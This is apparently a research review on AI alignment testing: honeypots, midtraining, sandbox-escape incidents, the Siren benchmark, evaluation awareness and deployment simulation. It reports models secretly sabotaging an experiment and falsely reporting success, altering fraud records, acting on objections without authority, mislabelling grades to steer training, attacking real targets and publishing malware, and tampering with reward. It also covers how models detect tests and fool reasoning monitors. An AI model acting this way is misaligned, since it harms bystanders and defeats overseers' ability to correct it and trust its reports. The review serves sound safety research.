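Models given honeypot training or advice training could score equally well on the honeypots without being equally good overall. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on scenarios close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on their held-out assessment. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of safety training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

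Suppose there are 100 kinds of dilemma, and a model misbehaves in 20% of cases of each kind. Developers test three kinds, train on close copies of those three, and bring their rates down to 1%. If nothing carries over, the average across all 100 is

$$\frac{3\times 1\% + 97\times 20\%}{100}\approx 19.4\%.$$

The test result has improved 20-fold, but the model has hardly changed. The three tests also no longer give a fair idea of the other 97, as they did before the training, so the developers have lost their means of noticing the problem. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on the tests risky for this reason, though they consider it sensible for a narrow fault such as vulnerability to one particular jailbreak.

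Publishing a test can also make it less reliable for models trained later. The blackmail study came out after Sonnet 4's pretraining ended, but newer models' training data may include descriptions of it. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that models from four vendors took no harmful actions in its replication of the published blackmail and espionage scenarios, and calls for harder, less public scenarios.

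Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Some of this success may depend on the models recognising the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below the 2025 rates, so recognising the test probably doesn't account for most of the improvement.

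### Documents and stories about well-behaved AI

If a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training doesn't cover a situation, developers can also try to change what it learned. Kutasov and colleagues trained pretrained models on more text of the same general kind, before any chat training. Some of the documents were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts that discussed Claude's constitution. Others were stories about AI characters who behaved well. None targeted blackmail or the other honeypots.

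To get enough variety, the researchers had Claude list about 100 types of document and divide them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for scepticism about AI. Claude wrote documents of each subtype, and fresh copies of Claude then revised and scored them for consistency with the constitution.

A large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% comes from a model with only a small amount of general chat training, so it isn't comparable with Sonnet 4's 22% average. Blackmail kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens. In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations. Misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. The researchers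 don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have had the same effect.

Models learned the facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form. But they didn't fully take on the character the documents described. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when the researchers asked what it thought than when they asked what Claude thought.

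Other researchers have had mixed results with this approach. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well in fictional scenarios, then trained it in reasoning. On agentic tests, its average score was no better than that of a model trained without the documents, or even of one trained on documents about AI systems choosing badly. The experiments don't directly contradict each other, because OpenAI used a narrower collection of documents than Anthropic and left out safety training, but they do suggest that such documents aren't enough on their own.

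*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training can undo the effect. The models in the study assigned ships to trade routes, either by following a fictional charter or by choosing the most profitable option. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about following the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the most profitable choice also followed the charter. When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) favouring profit over the charter, the resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often.

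In a further experiment, the documents covered all seven of the charter's rules, but the later examples demonstrated only five. The largest model followed the other two rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% of the time without them. The documents clearly improved behaviour in situations that the examples left out, but did not make it reliable.

### Unused tools and later reinforcement learning

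Anthropic also tried a very simple way to make its chat training more varied. In most of its existing safety environments, a user made a harmful request and the model had to handle it properly. The researchers kept the user's message unchanged but added descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and longer, more varied background instructions.

Performance on the honeypots improved faster when training included these environments. Kutasov and colleagues call the improvement "small but significant", so the environments don't replace realistic practice in using tools. They changed the tools and the background instructions together, so either change could have caused the improvement. They conclude that variety in safety training helps, although the theoretical work on reward-seeking gives a reason to check what else varied training encourages.

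The researchers also tested whether later reinforcement learning would erase the effects of early safety training. They trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on the constitution documents, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better before reinforcement learning still behaved better afterward. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that gains from agentic safety training survived later training for helpfulness.

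In Anthropic's experiment, however, the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues tested the opposite case. They taught models a constitution that forbade helping with serious harm, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. Halfway through the reinforcement learning, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the difference had almost disappeared.

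The constitution had changed how the models justified these harmful answers. In 92% of cases, they reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model reasoned this way in only 34% of its harmful answers after the same training. Kutasov and colleagues likewise don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

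### New failures in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the original scenarios could no longer reveal much about Claude, so Lynch and colleagues wrote new ones and ran them on models from six developers. They used Petri, a program in which one AI model plays the users, colleagues and tools that another model encounters. For four of the models, the table shows how many of 20 runs produced each kind of behaviour.

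| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging an experiment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Interfering with it without permission, but saying so | 13 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Altering records that could be evidence of fraud | 8 | 1 | 13 | 6 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the sabotage scenario, an AI laboratory plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent running the experiment has already objected on the model's behalf, and the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Gemini replaced the data that would have removed the representations with zeros, so the experiment ran normally but had no effect. Gemini then reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked directly whether anything was missing from the report.

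In the fraud scenario, the founder of a failing start-up has paid himself $35,000 and wants help closing the company. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, and later removed the payment from a list of assets. It finally refused when the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes. In other runs it spotted the fraud early and declined to help, or used the founder's laptop to warn the investors without his knowledge.

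The fourth row comes from a scenario in which an AI company publishes a misleading safety result. The counts leave out a subtler failure that the researchers couldn't reliably score automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 raised the problem with the company's leaders, who told it to drop the matter. When it found it couldn't contact outsiders itself, it gave a frightened junior employee the evidence, described ways to get it out of the company, and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies.

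When Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 2025, it put its own goal or survival ahead of ethics. In the worst behaviour in these scenarios, newer Claude models more often acted on an ethical objection without authority, when they could have refused openly. Training in ethical reasoning might not correct this, and could conceivably encourage it if the training leaves out the limits on what an agent may do about its objections. The scenarios weren't designed to test this, and Anthropic's constitution does tell Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining over more drastic action.

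The counts are too small to rank the models. When a behaviour never appears in $n$ runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval, the kind of margin of error that Lynch and colleagues used, is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n+1.96^2}=\frac{3.84}{23.84}\approx 16\%\quad\text{for } n=20.$$

A model with no failures in the table could therefore misbehave in roughly one run in six. Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in three of its 20 runs, which gives a range of about 5% to 36% for its true rate. It might therefore be no worse than the models that never did so.

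The search for scenarios also biased the results. Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept changing it to bring out interesting failures. Another model's low score may only mean that nobody found a version that would make it fail. Gemini also mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, more often than any other model. It sabotaged the experiment about as often when it didn't mention this, but with so few runs the researchers couldn't rule out a connection.

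In the paper's largest experiment, Claude models graded 18 transcripts in which another Claude had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The grader only had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no. According to the prompt, developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to behave this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts, and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%.

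When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, these rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts and correct answers were the same, so the graders were evidently responding to how developers would use the label. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1% of attempts under the original prompt, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues Claude models tend to care about. A similar test built around another model's values might give a different ranking.

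A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mostly because the model gave no usable label in about three-quarters of attempts. Refusing to grade is acceptable because a developer can see the refusal and ask a person to grade instead. Sonnet 4.6 was less reliable, giving the wrong label in 26.7% of attempts even when the researchers added an explicit option to decline under the original definition.

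This matters for Anthropic's own training methods, which rely on Claude to write the dilemmas, rewrite the answers and score the documents. Lynch and colleagues didn't test Claude in those roles. If Claude quietly favoured its own views in them, the bias could pass into the next model's training, and a perfect score on the blackmail test would not reveal it.

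## Sandbox escapes in 2026: simulated tests beside real incidents

The executives, investors and colleagues in these honeypots were fictional, so nobody could get hurt. But in the summer of 2026, testers discovered that models in cybersecurity exercises had attacked real organisations and tried to deceive real people. While doing this, some of the models had written that everything around them was simulated.

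Anthropic has since published Siren, a large set of simulated tests that give an agent a way out of its permitted area. Anthropic's newest models misuse what they find outside far less often than Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the worst incidents. Better training may explain this, but newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

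### Anthropic's incidents

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

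Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt said that the setting was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises, the connection was in fact open, so the models had no need to break out of anything. The prompt also set no limits on where they could look. The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

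- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
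- **An internal research model** broke into one company's application. Later it worked out that its target had no connection with the exercise, and stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that is a poor estimate of how often Claude would behave like this given the opportunity, because most of the runs probably never had both an open connection and a target that the model couldn't reach as intended. The review also missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among them. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

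Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no indication of misbehaviour this severe. They never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended scope. That situation arose through a configuration mistake.

### What the models believed

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for parts of the exercise. It has since withdrawn this judgement, and regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic now sees two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a narrow task even when this could cause harm.

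The researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model mentioned possible real-world harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had responded to several signs that the environment was real by remarking that its planned step would succeed either way.

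The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system than the model had been at the time. Mythos 5 could evidently read the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish. But the copies also hadn't read the prompt's false statement that there was no internet, so part of the difference may come from the original model trusting the prompt.

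The same method gave mixed results for the other two models. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so it responded to limits once it noticed them. The internal research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, although its decision to stop in the original incident had looked like the most encouraging event of the summer.

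Biased reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's chain of thought after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to misclassify the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that can block an action before it happens reliably caught the behaviour.

### The UK institute's test and its replays

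The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident in July 2026, during a comparison of two simulated networks. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access to see what the models could do with the resources of a human attacker, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

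The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and made up people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the 95% Wilson interval extends from about 11% to 35%. Even this range is too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

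The blogger Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" from agents with open internet access and no filters. The exercise also pushed the models towards attacking. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. However, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in only one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44, though some of those five may have been less capable of it.

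Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents at different organisations had one failure in common: "they weren't being monitored". Better monitoring would have limited the damage, but the lack of it doesn't explain why a model with safety training attacked strangers.

In October the institute tried to find out by replaying the exercise with simulated people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. This could mean that the model would attack even a real bystander, or that it correctly treated the claim as false, since the replay was a simulation.

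Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give some evidence against the innocent reading in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. When it reasoned that its targets were simulated, its justifications were invalid. Its answers to direct questions don't prove that it had the same thought while working, but they do show that it was able to reach that conclusion.

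Models from other developers showed similar results. In September, UK AISI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Newer models therefore don't always behave better.

### Training that made the behaviour worse or better

Anthropic found no single cause of the behaviour in its training. One suspected cause was reinforcement learning in environments where a model could earn reward by cheating, or only by cheating. To test the effect of such environments, Anthropic trained an Opus-sized model on 80 of them, all taken from its real training or its quality reviews. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the same model did nothing as severe.

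That is good evidence that flawed environments can produce this sort of behaviour, but the evidence that they did so in Mythos 5 is weaker. Anthropic had frozen changes to its environments for about a month in the spring and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, though human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. Anthropic also found some biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs. If the environments had directly rewarded that reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on, but it didn't.

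By contrast, adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. Anthropic thinks the added environments may explain some of the improvement in its newer models. In a simulated copy of the exercise that had gone wrong, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

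In the institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

### Siren

The incidents at Anthropic and the institute were unplanned and involved too few runs to compare models or measure the effect of training. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, used Siren to create opportunities to escape and repeat them many times. They gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task.

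*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes 26 defective sandboxes, built with several common kinds of isolation, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The useful thing outside the sandbox may be a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. The task description may add pressure, such as urgency or a request to search, but it never tells the model to leave the sandbox or permits it to use anything outside. The defective sandboxes all sit inside a stronger one, so an agent that gets out still can't reach a real system.

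Siren records three levels of behaviour. Imagine an agent that has to repair a failed backup and discovers that it can see a folder belonging to the host computer:

1. It reaches outside, by opening the folder or trying to.
2. It uses what it finds, such as a password that would make the backup work.
3. It uses the password without any reasonable ground for thinking it may. Anthropic calls this misaligned use.

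The levels give very different impressions of the same models. The Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside, or tried to, in 21–32% of scenarios. But their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6–1.6%, as Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, also reports, against 25.8% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 came in between, at 12.7%. From these ranges, the newest models went on to misaligned use in somewhere between 2% and 8% of the cases in which they reached outside. (The system card for Mythos 5.2 also gives results from a weakened sandbox, but on a different measure, so its percentages aren't comparable with these.)

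The rate fell at least 16-fold within a few months, from 25.8% to 1.6% or less. Anthropic had added training on respecting boundaries, using both examples to imitate and reinforcement learning environments. It thinks this may have helped but hasn't established the cause. The models differ in many other ways, and no published experiment compares the same model trained with and without the new data.

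Siren could also become less informative over time. Anthropic now runs it on new models before release and uses the results to decide what to address. If the company then trains models on scenarios much like Siren's, a low score will be weaker evidence of how they respond to other kinds of temptation. This happened with the blackmail test when Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots close to it.

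The remaining 21–32% is still a concern because an agent that often looks outside the sandbox will sometimes accidentally find something harmful to touch, even if it rarely misuses what it finds. Models reached outside 68–96% less often when the prompt described the sandbox, stated its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked access. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or lower.

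This fits Anthropic's recommendation, drawn from its own incidents, that prompts should state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). A model that finds a claim to be false has to guess what else in the prompt is false, and may conclude that the internet it can reach is simulated. An instruction applies whether the internet is real or simulated.

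Anthropic also gave models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, and had a separate program check each action before it ran. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5. The true rate in those five models could still be above zero, and how far above depends on how independent the scenarios are. If 1,700 scenarios count as independent trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is about 0.2%. If scenarios in the same sandbox tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively closer to 26 trials, and the upper end is about 13%.

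### Two meanings of "this is a test"

Claude Fable 5.2 reportedly takes shortcuts in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told that the run is a test of its behaviour. This result, like OpenAI's from editing o3's reasoning, suggests that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. Anthropic, however, thinks Claude behaves better when it believes a scenario is real. In its recreations of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated.

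These findings can both be right, because a model's statement that it is in a test can have two meanings. One is that somebody is judging its conduct, which is a reason for restraint. The other is that the people and systems around it aren't real, so an attack would hurt nobody. Telling Fable 5.2 that its behaviour is being tested conveys the first meaning, while a capture-the-flag exercise suggests the second and also rewards the model for breaking in.

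Anthropic's own account of biased reasoning exposes a weakness in the evidence for its view. A model may conclude that everything is simulated because that conclusion lets it continue its task. Its statement that the scenario is simulated would then come before every harmful action without causing it, and convincing the model that the scenario was real might not prevent the action. Opus 4.7 continued acting against a company it had identified as real. In the 2025 study, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it judged the situation to be real. Anthropic's view may well hold for its newest models in hacking exercises, but it can't safely be extended to every kind of temptation.

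Suspicion of a test has become almost universal in some settings. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. By the formula used earlier for o3, the measured rate $R$ and the share $a$ of episodes in which the model suspects a test put a limit on $r_0$, its rate of misbehaviour in the others:

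$$r_0 \le \frac{R}{1-a}.$$

With $a=0.96$, the misbehaviour rate when the model does not suspect a test could be up to 25 times the measured rate. If a test found misbehaviour in 1% of all episodes, the rate could be as high as 25% in the episodes without suspicion. This upper limit assumes that the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious. Considering that something might be a test is also weaker than believing it, and may not affect behaviour at all. But when only one episode in 25 is free of suspicion, developers need a very large test to learn how the model behaves in those episodes, which matter most.

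METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this problem in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6. It broadly agreed with the report but thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour.

Training on scenarios that all look like tests could make this worse by teaching a model to behave well only in tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a model can tell evaluation from real use and how likely it is to do so. A model that rarely mentions tests could still have learned to recognise them, and further training could teach it to use that ability.

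### More realistic settings

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *AutoHoney* presents an automated system that plants honeypots in real production codebases. For example, an agent given an ordinary request to reorganise code might find that it could disable an oversight mechanism in the process. The researchers placed honeypots in four codebases and gave several leading models a conflicting goal through the system prompt, planted documentation or hints in the code.

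How often the models schemed depended strongly on whether they had a goal, how serious the threat to it was and how broad their task was. Urgency made little difference. The content of the goal mattered less than having one, and even the goal "promote mechanical pencils" led to substantial scheming. Recognising the test usually suppressed the scheming, but some models schemed anyway.

An instruction to promote mechanical pencils may well reveal that a scenario is artificial, even though using real code removes one clue. Because the researchers provided the goals, the experiment tests what models do once they have a conflicting goal but doesn't measure how often they would acquire one. Developers can get still closer to real use by replaying production traffic, though ordinary traffic contains few of the temptations that a honeypot is meant to supply.

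Giving an agent a live internet connection makes a test very realistic, but it also lets the agent attack real people, as the institute discovered. Anthropic calls for a broader discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk. Simulated services behind a strong outer sandbox, as in Siren, can provide some of the same realism, but only if the simulation is good enough to fool a model that is looking for flaws.

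Another objection is that the more closely tests resemble the world, the less a model can infer from a realistic appearance. Cybersecurity exercises already include so many lifelike details that, as Anthropic points out, a target's realism isn't clear evidence that it lies outside the exercise. A model trained on thousands of convincing simulations may come to assume that real systems are simulated too. Training could instead reward models for keeping to the same limits whether a system seems real or simulated, so they don't need to guess.

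Training on more realistic scenarios could also make a model better at spotting those that are still artificial. The sleeper agents learned to distinguish near-misses from their real trigger in a similar way. It is unclear whether a model would learn this from honeypots, because behaving well in every scenario would earn just as much reward.

### Deployment that resembles tests

Developers could also make real use look more like testing, for instance by planting honeypots among an agent's ordinary jobs. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would then have to behave well all the time.

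Because dangerous opportunities are so rare, this might not take many honeypots. If one arises once in 100 million episodes, a billion episodes contain about ten. Add 1,000 honeypots that look the same, and a model facing such an opportunity should put the chance $q$ that it is a test at

$$q=\frac{1000}{1010}\approx 0.99.$$

Suppose a scheming model would gain $G$ by misbehaving in a real case and lose $L$ if it misbehaved in a test. Misbehaving is worthwhile only if

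$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L,$$

so $G$ has to be about 100 times $L$. That would deter a model from petty fraud. It might not deter one with a chance to escape human control permanently, because the prize could be worth far more than 100 times the penalty. The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell the honeypots apart, which brings back the problem of realism.

This kind of deterrence doesn't change the model's aims. The model would behave well only while it thought somebody was checking, like the late version of o3 that kept its promises when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Planting honeypots in customers' work would also cost money and could interfere with that work.

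The 2026 incidents raise a more serious objection. A model that expects 99% of tempting situations to be staged has good reason to think that the people in them don't exist. Expecting a test helps if the model behaves well because it fears being caught, but a model that holds back only when it thinks somebody could get hurt would lose its reason to do so. Mythos 5 did its worst damage while insisting that the real internet was a simulation, and filling real use with simulations would make that belief more reasonable.

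### Keeping facts about tests out of training data

Developers might also remove descriptions of tests from training data. A model trained without text about honeypots, blackmail scenarios or the organisations that run them should be worse at recognising a test. This is most useful for specific published scenarios, which a later model might otherwise memorise almost word for word.

However, it conflicts with openness. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could study it, and the institute published its incident report so that others could learn from it. News outlets then retold both stories. Every such document helps outside researchers, but future models can also learn from it what tests look like. Filtering out the originals would leave the retellings, and an agent with a search engine could look up whatever had been removed.

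A model can also work out a lot from its surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside one of its sandboxes. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Removing every document about the institute from a model's training wouldn't remove the traces the agent found. Reinforcement learning can also make models more suspicious, as OpenAI found with o3 and o4-mini, and that training doesn't depend on reading about tests.

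Filtering could also make models worse at legitimate work. Developers increasingly use models to write scenarios, grade transcripts and study safety, and a model needs to know what a honeypot is to build a good one.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count a model's harmful actions as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. Evaluators can apply this rule without fooling the model. The July incidents strongly support it, because Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing about real people. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, since the model may be behaving well because of that suspicion.

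## OpenAI's deployment simulation and the arithmetic of rare failures

Honeypots in weakened sandboxes show what a model does when it is tempted, but not how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to estimate this before release, called deployment simulation. Researchers have a new model reply to real conversations that people had with an older one, and grade the replies. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and GPT-5.2 was no more likely to think it was being tested in the replays than in live conversations. But the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and people send the most popular models billions of messages a day.

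### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
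4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The new model writes only one reply to each conversation, so the method doesn't show how the user would have responded. In early trials, simulating several turns did not meaningfully change the estimates.

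For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It fixed the final forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The table gives five of these forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
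| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Passing off a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast is impressive because lying about tools tripled, as the replays predicted. The last two forecasts got even the direction of the change wrong.

OpenAI's existing tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the replays on kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the existing tests in 7. But simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 was about as accurate overall as using the replays. The replays were more accurate than this assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of content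 whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. These kinds matter most for a decision about release, but a developer doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

The last row of the table describes what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a shortcut in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later audited simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, they found the shortcut, so the method would have exposed it before release. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in the period, and it was fairly easy to find because it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study.

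Yet the replays underestimated how often GPT-5.4 took the same shortcut by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They checked this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes any difference in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

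### How often GPT-5.2 suspected a test

The researchers showed complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. The copies labelled 5.38% of live conversations and 5.12% of replays as tests. They did the same for between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from standard test suites, which included coding problems, competition mathematics and scheming tests from the research on o3. They seemed to recognize most of these from obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. The live conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

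In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 also wrote that it was in an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming tests, but in only 0.018% of live conversations and 0.007% of replays.

This makes the measured rates much easier to interpret. The calculation that gave a limit of 25 times the measured rate for Mythos 5.2 gives a limit of only 1.05 times for GPT-5.2 on the replays. The comparison assumes that GPT-5.2's answers to a direct question indicate what it suspects while working. A more capable model might also find clues in the replays that GPT-5.2 missed.

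### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files have usually changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the developers want to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents. The simulating model had access to the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. If the new agent ran the same command as the old one, the simulating model could return the same result, including any failure.

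To measure realism, the researchers showed a version of GPT-5.4 one real continuation and one simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of this extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had all of it, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

When the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own work, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. These are good results for what may be the hardest setting. But the original record becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's, so the simulation has the least information to draw on when a new model does something its predecessor never did.

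### What a clean sample rules out

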